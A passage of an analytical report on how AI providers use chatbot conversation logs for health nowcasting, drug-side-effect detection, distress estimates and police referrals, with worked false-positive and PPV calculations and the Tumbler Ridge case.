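Providers have more control than these researchers did because they can keep an old model running internally. But even if they keep using the same classifier, its error rates can change. If a new assistant writes longer replies that mention more diseases, a classifier that reads the whole conversation may produce more false alarms.

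### From search to assistants

People are also moving some of their questions from search engines to assistants. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers and found that searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household adopted ChatGPT. Five to seven months later, searches were down by about 39% of their earlier average. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of a roughly 20% fall. Households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the fall.

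These figures cover searches on all topics. The evidence on health specifically comes mainly from surveys. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people online and found that 98% used search engines for health information and 21% used chatbots. A later poll by the health-policy organisation KFF found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information in the past year, 68% had used search engines and 80% had asked doctors. YouGov likewise found that people still most often turned first to search engines and health professionals.

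So far, many people seem to be using assistants alongside search. But the questions that they move from search to assistants may not be typical. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 18% of US adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Yun and Bickmore's chatbot users also tended to be younger. Searches about embarrassing conditions and searches by young people may therefore decline first.

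Search-based models usually rely on query shares, so a decline in searching would distort their estimates if health searches fell faster than others. If health searches fell by 40% and all searches by 20%, the share of health searches would drop by a quarter, and a model with fixed weights would estimate a fall in illness even if illness had not changed. Weekly refitting, as in ARGO, can correct for a gradual decline, but it cannot restore the information lost when people stop searching, and that loss will matter most in small areas.

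### Keeping a series comparable

No single method deals with every kind of drift. For classifier changes, the simplest method is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled conversations and score them with each new classifier. Any difference between the old and new scores must come from the classifier, because the conversations are the same.

The set has to be large, however. At the false positive rates in the table, the old classifier would wrongly flag about five of 10,000 non-cases and the new one about nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 non-cases, the counts would be about 50 and 90, a clear difference. A fixed set also goes out of date as people and assistants change how they write, and privacy rules may prevent a provider from keeping real conversations for years. Artificial conversations avoid the privacy problem but may be easier to classify than real ones.

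Running the old and new classifiers side by side on current conversations avoids the ageing problem. After a few weeks, the analyst can work out how the two compare and adjust the series. In the example, the new classifier gives 0.210% where the old one gives 0.170%. The analyst should subtract 0.04 percentage points from the new figures, because the classifiers differ only in their false alarms. Dividing by their ratio, about 1.24, gives the same result at first, but it fails when the illness spreads. If the number of people revealing the illness triples, the old classifier would give 0.410% and the new one 0.450%, which division would adjust to 0.364%, 11% too low. The analyst can't tell which adjustment to use from a short overlap in a quiet season.

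Changes to the assistant need a different approach, since a person cannot have the same conversation with two versions. With a public log of product changes, outsiders would at least know when to be suspicious. The log should give the name of each new feature, the date, the countries and the share of users affected. Mistral announced in its release notes that it was moving accounts in phases from 14 September, but the researchers' account moved on the 27th. Anyone who used the published start date would have looked for the break almost two weeks too early. If a provider makes dozens of changes a month, the log would also contain several possible explanations for every jump in the data.

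A staggered release can do better. If the provider gives an update to a random half of its users first, the other half shows what would have happened without it:

effect of update = change among users with it − change among users without it

Suppose the measured share rises from 0.170% to 0.225% among users with the update and from 0.170% to 0.185% among the rest. The update accounts for 0.040 percentage points of the rise, and the other 0.015 comes from something that affected both groups, such as more illness or a news story. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's rollout in a similar way, but without random assignment, so they drew their comparison group from Gemini users, who may have differed in other ways.

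Random assignment solves that problem only while the two groups stay separate. Most companies want to give everyone an improved product quickly, but some effects take time to appear. In the DeepMind trial, disclosures rose faster with memory over the five days, so a one-day comparison could have missed most of the difference.

Regular surveys are the only one of these methods that could measure the disclosure rate itself. They would ask people whether they had the condition and, if so, whether they had told an assistant. For rare conditions, the surveys would have to be very large. If 1% of people had the condition, a survey of 3,500 would find about 35 of them, of whom about five would have told an assistant at a disclosure rate of 15% and seven at 20%. Reliably detecting a change from 15% to 20% would take roughly 90,000 people in each survey. For winter colds, if a fifth of people had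 one, about 4,500 would be enough.

Respondents may also misjudge what they revealed. Participants in the DeepMind trial who had a model with memory did not rate their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, even though the researchers counted more disclosures in their conversations. To avoid relying on recall, a provider could ask a random sample of users about their health and, with their consent, compare the answers with their conversations. People who consent are likely to be more open than average, so this would probably overestimate the disclosure rate.

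## Estimating population trends and noticing new harms

Search logs can reveal harms as well as track known diseases. In *Web-scale pharmacovigilance* (2013), White, Tatonetti and colleagues looked for signs that two widely used drugs, the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol-lowering drug pravastatin, were raising people's blood sugar. Neither seems to affect blood sugar much on its own, but together they can raise it.

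### A drug interaction in search logs

The researchers used searches from 2010 by about 6 million people who had agreed to share them. They compared people who had searched for only paroxetine, only pravastatin, or both, and counted how many in each group had also searched for high blood sugar or related terms such as "blurry vision". About 10% of those who had searched for both drugs had also searched for these terms, compared with about 5% for paroxetine alone and 4% for pravastatin alone.

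This difference might not come from an interaction between the drugs. People who look up two drugs may be sicker than people who look up one, or may search more, and either would make them more likely to search for almost any symptom. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on 31 pairs of drugs already known to interact and raise blood sugar and 31 pairs with no known effect on it. Everyone in this comparison had looked up two drugs. The signal was usually stronger for the known interactions, although the results for the two sets overlapped.

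The team knew which drug pair and which side effect to look for because some of its members had already found the interaction in reports sent to the US drug regulator. They published that finding in 2011, so publicity about it cannot explain searches made in 2010. The study is good evidence that the log contained a signal before the public knew of the danger, but much weaker evidence that somebody scanning the log would have found it, because a thousand drugs make about 500,000 pairs and each pair could have many side effects.

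White, Harpaz and colleagues ran a larger test in *Toward Enhanced Pharmacovigilance Using Patient-Generated Data on the Internet*, using searches by 80 million consenting users and a standard list of known drug reactions. Searches detected the reactions about as well as official reports did, and the two sources complemented each other. Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2013) suggest in *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs* that the sources complement each other because regulators tend to hear about severe reactions that start soon after someone takes a drug, while searches also pick up milder ones that start later.

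But people can only search for something they have noticed. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a study of online forums for people with Parkinson's disease. Patients wrote about reactions that worried them, such as scarring, but did not mention metabolic reactions that only a doctor could have diagnosed. High blood sugar is also a metabolic problem, but it can cause noticeable symptoms, such as blurred vision.

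Conversation logs could improve on this method, because a user may tell an assistant that they take both drugs and say when the blurred vision began. But an analyst would have to leave out any symptoms that the assistant raised first.

### What people ask Copilot about health

Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of users' health conversations with a single assistant. It covers more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026, excluding those from business and education accounts. Software removed names and contact details, and a language model wrote a short summary of each conversation. A classifier then sorted the conversations by what the user wanted, using 12 categories designed by Microsoft's clinicians.

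General health information was the largest category, at 40.7% of conversations. Academic work made up 11.6%, medical paperwork 9.8%, and fitness and lifestyle 9.0%. Questions about symptoms made up 10.9% and questions about existing conditions 8.0%, so nearly one conversation in five was clearly about a health problem that the user or someone they knew had.

The true share is probably higher, because the classifier put unclear cases under general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or just curious. On the other hand, about one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or a parent. These conversations belong in a count of ill people but not in a count of ill users.

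Symptoms and emotional problems made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that this is when doctors are hardest to reach. Part of the increase may reflect people doing less medical paperwork after office hours.

Clinical scientists checked the classifier by labelling some conversations themselves. The study reports that their labels agreed with the classifier's but gives no agreement rate, so readers can't correct the percentages for errors. It also covers only January, which is an unusual month because of New Year's resolutions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they saw what people asked but not what happened to them afterwards.

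Many health conversations also contain little detail. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues extracted about 11,000 health conversations from two public collections. In 55% of them, the user sent only one message, and the average message was 24 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their situation. Mental health conversations were an exception, since people often explained what was troubling them.

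### No tested nowcast yet

Nobody appears to have published a disease nowcast based on conversations with AI assistants and checked it against official figures. Searches of the research literature and news up to late 2026 found none.

Public health agencies have published little about their use of AI. Harrison (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records and found only eight reports of AI in use, such as chatbots and symptom checkers. The review excluded work on outbreaks, so it could not have found a flu nowcast. Research on outbreaks has mostly used text other than AI conversations. *Natural Language Processing for Digital Health* calls the use of language models in this field "still nascent" and describes a study that extracted COVID-19 symptoms from social media posts. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe,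 but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes exploratory work in which AI summarised scattered outbreak information.

The main obstacle is probably access to the data, because the providers hold the logs. Microsoft's classifier already records any symptoms that users mention. About 22% of the Copilot conversations came from the United States. If the same is true of questions about symptoms, a sample of 500,000 conversations would include about 12,000 such questions from Americans, or 2,700 a week. If one in ten described a flu-like illness, the weekly count would be about 270, and chance would rarely move it by more than 35. That would be enough to detect a national epidemic, but a state with 2% of the population would supply only five or six such conversations a week.

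A convincing test would take several winters. It would also have to show that estimates from the conversations were more accurate than repeating the last official figure, a standard that Google Flu Trends failed to meet.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of people whose conversations show signs of serious distress, with separate figures for three problems. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

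| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Emotional reliance means an attachment to the model that may come at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows should not be added together.

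OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably because the conversations are so rare. It also says that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it does not say how many false positives there are. If the system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, those errors would account for most of the 0.07% in the first row, unless OpenAI had already corrected for them.

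The same post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure is not a check on these estimates, because it does not measure how well the system recognises a user with psychosis.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests using long simulated conversations, but gave no new estimates of how common the three problems were. If the old percentages still held, 900 million users would include 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI had changed the model since the first measurements, and it had warned that later ones might not be comparable.

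### Cause, relief or record

A figure such as 0.15% can look tiny next to ordinary rates of mental illness. Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

The comparison doesn't work, because the American figures cover a whole year and OpenAI's cover a week. OpenAI's yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The American figure also includes people who had serious thoughts of suicide but no plan, and many of them would never mention those thoughts to a chatbot.

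A better comparison would follow the same people outside the product. A survey could ask a sample of ChatGPT users and similar people who do not use an assistant the same questions about their mental health. This would show whether the users are more distressed, but not why, since distressed people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

The writer Andy Masley argues that large numbers of troubled users are no reason to blame the technology. Reports of people with spiritual delusions about AI multiplied around the time ChatGPT's user numbers doubled. Twice as many users would include twice as many people prone to delusions, even if the chatbot affected no one.

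This is a good objection to using head counts as evidence of harm, but it does not show that the chatbot is harmless. A product with many vulnerable users could still make some of them worse. Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. Without the chatbot, the figure for the same people might have been 0.10%, which would mean the chatbot is causing harm. It might also have been 0.20%, which would mean the chatbot is helping, or it might have been the same. The log would look identical in all three cases.

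OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave undesirable replies 65–80% less often in these areas. This doesn't show whether users felt better or came to less harm. Platformer hoped later data would show whether the problems themselves had become less common. But even a drop would be hard to interpret, because some people may stop and reveal less if the new model suggests a crisis line early in the conversation.

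OpenAI could learn more from a randomised, staggered release if it also asked users with and without the update to fill in a standard mental health questionnaire some weeks later. This would measure the effect of the update, but to measure the effect of using ChatGPT in the first place, researchers would need to follow people from before they started using it.

Companies also choose what to publish. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI's estimates of distress were not flattering, but the company released them alongside the news that its model had improved. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

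### Finding patterns nobody specified

OpenAI began with three problems and looked for signs of them. Clio can instead form clusters of conversations first, and staff then decide which ones look worrying. Analysts can colour its map of clusters by size, growth or how often Claude refused, then look more closely at anything odd.

The method has worked best on coordinated abuse. In the spam network, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless and broke no rule. Tamkin and colleagues also describe a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and a case in which unusual traffic led staff to people reselling access to Claude. A simple search for matching text would have missed several of these schemes.

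Clio also found mistakes in Anthropic's other monitoring. Claude scored how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with how often the existing safety classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements included job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which the classifiers had flagged as harmful, and translations of sexually explicit text, which they had often missed. The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked.

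There is less evidence from major events. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude was doing so. Tamkin and colleagues write that the results helped staff improve safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't describe any specific harm the search found. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio to sort them into clusters. Many were ordinary, such as explanations of how the political system works. Although the search was for unknown harms, most of the activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

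Some harms may never form a suspicious cluster. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues stress that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Users may also be unaware that anything has gone wrong. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, a language model judged that an assistant had failed in some way in 63% of 100,000 WildChat conversations. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no clear sign of a problem. This is partly because many users sent only one message and had no later turn in which to complain, but even in longer conversations, users didn't react to about half of the failures. When someone accepts a wrong drug dose, the conversation looks like a success, much as the Parkinson's patients left no record of reactions they could not feel.

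### Why watching everything produces false alerts

A provider that doesn't know what to look for has to watch many clusters at once. Clio can find thousands in one dataset. Suppose that a provider follows 2,000 of them, keeping the categories fixed so that weeks are comparable. It sends an alert whenever a cluster's weekly count is so high that chance would produce it only one time in 100. If nothing at all has changed, the expected number of false alerts is:

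2,000 clusters × 0.01 = 20 a week, or 1,040 a year

Staff who investigated a thousand false alerts a year would soon stop taking them seriously. The provider could reduce this to one a year by flagging only counts that chance would produce at most once in 104,000 checks (2,000 clusters × 52 weeks). The table shows what each threshold means for a large and a small cluster, assuming conversations arrive independently.

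| Chance of a false alert per cluster each week | False alerts a year | Count needed if the usual number is 100 | Count needed if the usual number is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,040 | About 125 | 19 |
| 1 in 104,000 | 1 | About 146 | 27 |

With the stricter threshold, a small cluster has to grow to nearly three times its usual size before anyone looks at it. A new harm is likely to start in a small cluster, so the provider would learn about it later. Splitting the clusters by country or language makes the problem worse, because it creates more comparisons and smaller counts.

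An easier solution is to divide each week's conversations randomly into two halves. The analyst looks for unusual clusters in one half, then tests only those clusters in the other half. At the 1-in-100 threshold, about 20 clusters would pass the first test by chance each week, and an average of 0.2 would also pass the second, or about ten false alerts a year. Because each half contains fewer conversations, the analyst would also miss some weak but real signals.

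None of these thresholds filters out changes that are real but harmless. Questions about exam stress rise before exams, and a television programme can prompt thousands of people to ask about the same poison. Both halves of the data would show the increase. Before treating an alert as a new harm, staff would have to check the news, the season and recent product changes and, where the rules allow, read some of the conversations.

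After that, the provider needs evidence from outside the log. For example, after noticing a pattern in reports to the regulator about paroxetine and pravastatin, Tatonetti and colleagues examined the hospital records of 239 patients at three medical centres who had taken both drugs. Blood sugar rose by an average of 19 milligrams per decilitre after patients started the combination, and by 48 in those with diabetes. Patients who took only one of the drugs showed no such rise. An AI company has no blood tests to consult, so it would need a hospital or a drug regulator to carry out the same kind of check.

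## Flagging individual users: rare events and false alarms

The searches for paroxetine and pravastatin were good evidence about the drugs but poor evidence about any one patient. People who had searched for both were about twice as likely to look up signs of high blood sugar as people who had searched for paroxetine alone. Even if the interaction explained the whole difference, about half of those who looked up both drugs and a symptom would have had some other reason for looking up the symptom. A drug regulator can investigate the doubled rate without knowing which people those are, but a search engine that warned everyone in the group would be wrong about half the time.

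A provider faces worse odds when it looks for something rare, such as a user planning an attack.

### One user in a million

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged users who are true cases, depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = p·s ÷ (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

As before, p is the share of users with the condition, s is the sensitivity, and f is the false positive rate. The fraction divides correct flags by all flags.

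Suppose that an assistant has one billion users, roughly as many as ChatGPT, and that one in a million is planning violence. (Nobody knows the real share.) A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce:

- Correct flags: 1,000 planners × 0.9 = 900
- False flags: 999,999,000 other users × 0.001 = about 1,000,000

The PPV is about 0.09%. A flagged user is still about 900 times as likely to be planning violence as the average user, but police who visited every flagged user would visit about 1,100 harmless people for each planner they found.

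A classifier that caught every planner would add only 100 correct flags. Reducing the false positive rate would help far more, but half the flags would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.9 per million harmless users. Proving that the rate was that low would also be hard. To be 95% confident that it was below one in a million, analysts would have to test the classifier on about three million harmless users without a single false flag.

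Subtracting the expected number of false flags can correct a population estimate, such as OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, but it does not identify which users were wrongly flagged.

### Pancreatic cancer in search histories

A provider can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious cases, but then it misses most of the others. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) measured this trade-off for pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to treat. They wanted to know whether Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could warn people earlier based on the symptoms they had looked up.

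Because the researchers had no medical records, they looked for people who had typed something like "Just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer", and found 3,203. The cases were the 1,072 of these who had searched for at least one relevant symptom beforehand. The non-cases were about three million people who had searched for the same symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer.

A model then learned to distinguish the two groups by their earlier searches, using the symptoms, their order and timing, known risk factors and the person's estimated age. The order of the symptoms affected the prediction. A search for back pain, which is common and has many explanations, counted against cancer, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellowing skin counted towards it.

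The next table shows the results for 337 cases and 945,394 non-cases with long search histories, using data up to one week before the diagnosis query. The numbers of people are calculated from the published rates.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Cases found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 7.1% | 24 | 9 | 72% |
| 0.01% | 10.4% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 20.8% | 70 | 945 | 7% |
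| 1% | 36.2% | 122 | 9,454 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 242 | 94,539 | 0.3% |

The model is strong by a common overall measure, since it would rank a random case as more suspicious than a random non-case about 91% of the time. But finding most of the cases would mean warning almost 95,000 people who, as far as the researchers could tell, did not have cancer. At the strictest setting, most warnings would be right, but 93% of cases would get no warning. That setting still identified 6.5% of cases 21 weeks before the diagnosis query.

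Paparrizos and colleagues calculated that the strictest setting would correctly alert 52 people in the full sample and wrongly alert 30. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer got a much worse ratio from the same study in *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017). He imagined 100,000 users, of whom 10 had undetected pancreatic cancer. With a sensitivity of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, Bing would correctly alert one person with the cancer and wrongly alert about ten without it.

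Both calculations are correct, but Gigerenzer assumed a false positive rate ten times as high and a cancer about three and a half times as rare. With the lower false positive rate and a sensitivity of 5%, about one in three of his alerts would be correct. He objected that people who read about an "extremely low" false positive rate will assume that a warning is probably correct, which does not follow.

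The model could perform worse in practice than either calculation suggests. The main test left out people who had searched for pancreatic cancer without typing that they had it, many of whom were presumably worried or had a sick relative. The model did about as well on a separate set of logs that included such people, but less well when the researchers also trained it to treat them as non-cases. Two-thirds of the people who typed a diagnosis query had not looked up any of the listed symptoms first, so the 52 people correctly alerted were 5% of the cases but only 1.6% of everyone who typed such a query.

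The bigger weakness is that nobody confirmed any of the diagnoses. Paparrizos and colleagues offer some indirect support for them, since more than 40% of the cases soon searched for treatments, compared with 0.5% of the non-cases. But this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen non-cases who never searched for the disease. Someone with pancreatic cancer who never typed its name would count as a non-case, and a warning to that person as a false alarm.

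Studies of search data often don't confirm a diagnosis with the patient or another source. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* (Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues, 2025) screened 2,499 papers and rejected 1,361 of them for this reason. Studies that do link searches to medical records are usually much smaller.

Even a correct warning may not help. Paparrizos and colleagues suggested that earlier screening could increase the share of patients who survive for five years. Gigerenzer pointed out that the five years start at diagnosis, so diagnosing people earlier raises the survival rate even if no one lives longer.

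### From an automated flag to the police

Providers have people review what the software flags before taking the most serious actions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual process. Software first scans conversations and user behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. Trained staff then review the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a more detailed review or ban the user, who can appeal.

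Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to other people.

Human review acts as a second test on a group in which planners are much more common than among all users. If reviewers in the earlier example referred to the police 80% of the 900 planners and one in 1,000 of the harmless users flagged, the police would hear about 720 planners and about 1,000 harmless people. The PPV would rise from 0.09% to 42%.

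That assumes very good reviewers. The people who labelled ordinary chatbot conversations for OpenAI's usage study often disagreed even about the topic, and both the software and the reviewer might mistake a threat in a piece of fiction for a real one. At five minutes each, a million flags would also keep more than 40 reviewers busy for a year. A provider that could not hire that many would have to set the software to flag fewer conversations and accept that it would miss more planners.

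Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic compared the company's safety classifiers with Claude's concern scores and found a correlation of 0.71. Besides job applications and game statistics, the classifiers wrongly flagged some security-related programming questions and requests for help choosing a profile picture. They may also have missed harmful conversations. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes, though some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless.

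The correlation is between cluster averages, so it is weak evidence about individuals. Two systems could each flag 5% of the conversations in a cluster without flagging any of the same ones.

Clio is little help in finding a lone attacker, because one person's plan may not resemble anyone else's. Anthropic also does not automatically ban people when their conversations fall into a suspicious cluster, because the cluster could include harmless users.

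### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

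On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). About 25 other people were injured. The public learned of the earlier flag on 20 and 21 February, through reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

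Van Rootselaar had also opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. The ban may have left OpenAI knowing less about her, because nobody connected what she wrote on the new account with the earlier flag.

Several months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, OpenAI consulted mental health, behavioural and policing experts and made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She did not mention OpenAI reviewing old bans when the criteria changed. If the change came before the shooting, as "several months" suggests, such a review might have led OpenAI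 to report this account to the police in time.

O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds.

Victims' families and witnesses give a different account of the June decision, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that OpenAI's safety team recommended going to the police, and that company leaders overruled the team. They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. In his quoted remarks, Kwon neither confirmed nor denied that the safety team recommended going to the police.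 Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for the failure to report the account.

The lesson of the case depends on which account is right. If the plaintiffs are right, the software and the reviewers both worked as they should, and the failure came afterwards. OpenAI's account is that staff applied a rule that was too narrow. The conversations would help to settle this, but British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province is now suing OpenAI in California, where OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

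### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the number has changed since Tumbler Ridge. *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that there was no breakdown by place or outcome. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but because it selected them as successes, they cannot be used to estimate how often referrals help.

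Among about a billion users, 200 referrals is one for every five million people. If 1,000 users were planning violence that quarter, the referrals covered at most a fifth of them. If only 100 were, at least half of the referrals were mistaken. The total alone doesn't show whether the system misses most planners, mostly reports harmless people, or does both.

More data should come from OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, which the company plans to publish in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months.

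A referral can be hard to classify even when its details are public, as one recent arrest shows. According to a Florida arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), a 30-year-old woman told Claude on 26 September that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers reported them to the police, who charged her with making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary. Anthropic has not confirmed its part in the case.

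A referral seems reasonable because the messages named a target and a weapon. It may still count as a false alarm when calculating the PPV, since she might never have attacked anyone, and her arrest makes it impossible to know.

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI company wrongly referring a user to the police, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Someone who convinces the police they are not a threat after a frightening visit has little reason to tell a newspaper, and may never learn that a chatbot company reported them.

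### Child abuse material

OpenAI made 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The reports went to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs in the United States. That is about 63,000 reports a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals announced for the third quarter.

Part of the reason is probably that some of this material is much easier to identify. Hash-matching, one of the tools on OpenAI's list, turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of files already on record. Once investigators have confirmed that an image shows child abuse, a provider can recognise an exact copy without having to judge the image again. Two different files almost never produce the same code by accident, so f is close to zero and the PPV stays high however rare the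 offence is.

The provider also doesn't have to predict anything, because possessing or sharing the file is itself the offence. A violent conversation, by contrast, matters mainly because of what the user might do later.

The advantage disappears with new images and with text, which have no earlier copy to match. A classifier or a person then has to decide what the material is, and because cases are rare, false alarms become a problem again. OpenAI released another detection tool in November 2026, which it describes in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Its published total of 126,597 does not separate matches with known files from new material or give the number of users involved, so it is not a count of confirmed offenders.

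### Where to set the threshold

For violence, the right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let q be the probability that a user would carry out an attack, B the benefit of referring someone who would, and C the harm of referring someone who would not. A referral does more good than harm on average if:

q × B > (1 − q) × C

This is the same as q > C ÷ (B + C). If B is 100 times C, the provider should refer anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 1%, even though 99 out of 100 people at that threshold are harmless. A low PPV therefore doesn't by itself show that a provider refers too many people.

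People who want a lower threshold can point to this imbalance. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, while most harmless users would get over a visit from the police. The police can also check things the provider cannot see, such as whether the person owns a gun. OpenAI now accepts that waiting for a user to name a target and a date will miss attackers who never discuss them with a chatbot.

But C is sometimes large. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or a person may face charges over a violent fantasy. C also grows with the number of referrals, because police who receive thousands of weak reports have less time for the strong ones. Users who expect a police visit may stop mentioning violent thoughts. With a lower disclosure rate, the provider would detect fewer attackers, and those users would lose any help the assistant might have offered.

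B may also be smaller than it seems, because the police can do little about some warnings, just as an early cancer diagnosis may not lengthen a patient's life. If the police could prevent only one in ten of the attacks they heard about, B would fall from 100 times C to 10 times C, and the threshold would rise from about 1% to about 9%.

OpenAI's move to more flexible criteria looks sensible for accounts that reviewers have read and banned for planning violence. There are far fewer of these accounts than automated flags, and a person has found something seriously wrong in each. The case for sending automated flags straight to the police is very weak at error rates similar to those in the example.

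Milder measures can have a lower threshold because they do less harm when they are wrong. Mistakenly ending a novelist's chat, for example, does much less harm than mistakenly reporting the novelist to the police. In its October announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Since July, it has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. OpenAI has not published how many chats it expects to end by mistake.

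Better outcome data could settle much of the disagreement. The obvious first step is to record what the police found after each referral, including how often they found no threat. Deciding whether to lower the threshold would also require data on cases that OpenAI doesn't currently refer, especially those just below the threshold, because the extra referrals would be weaker on average than the current ones.

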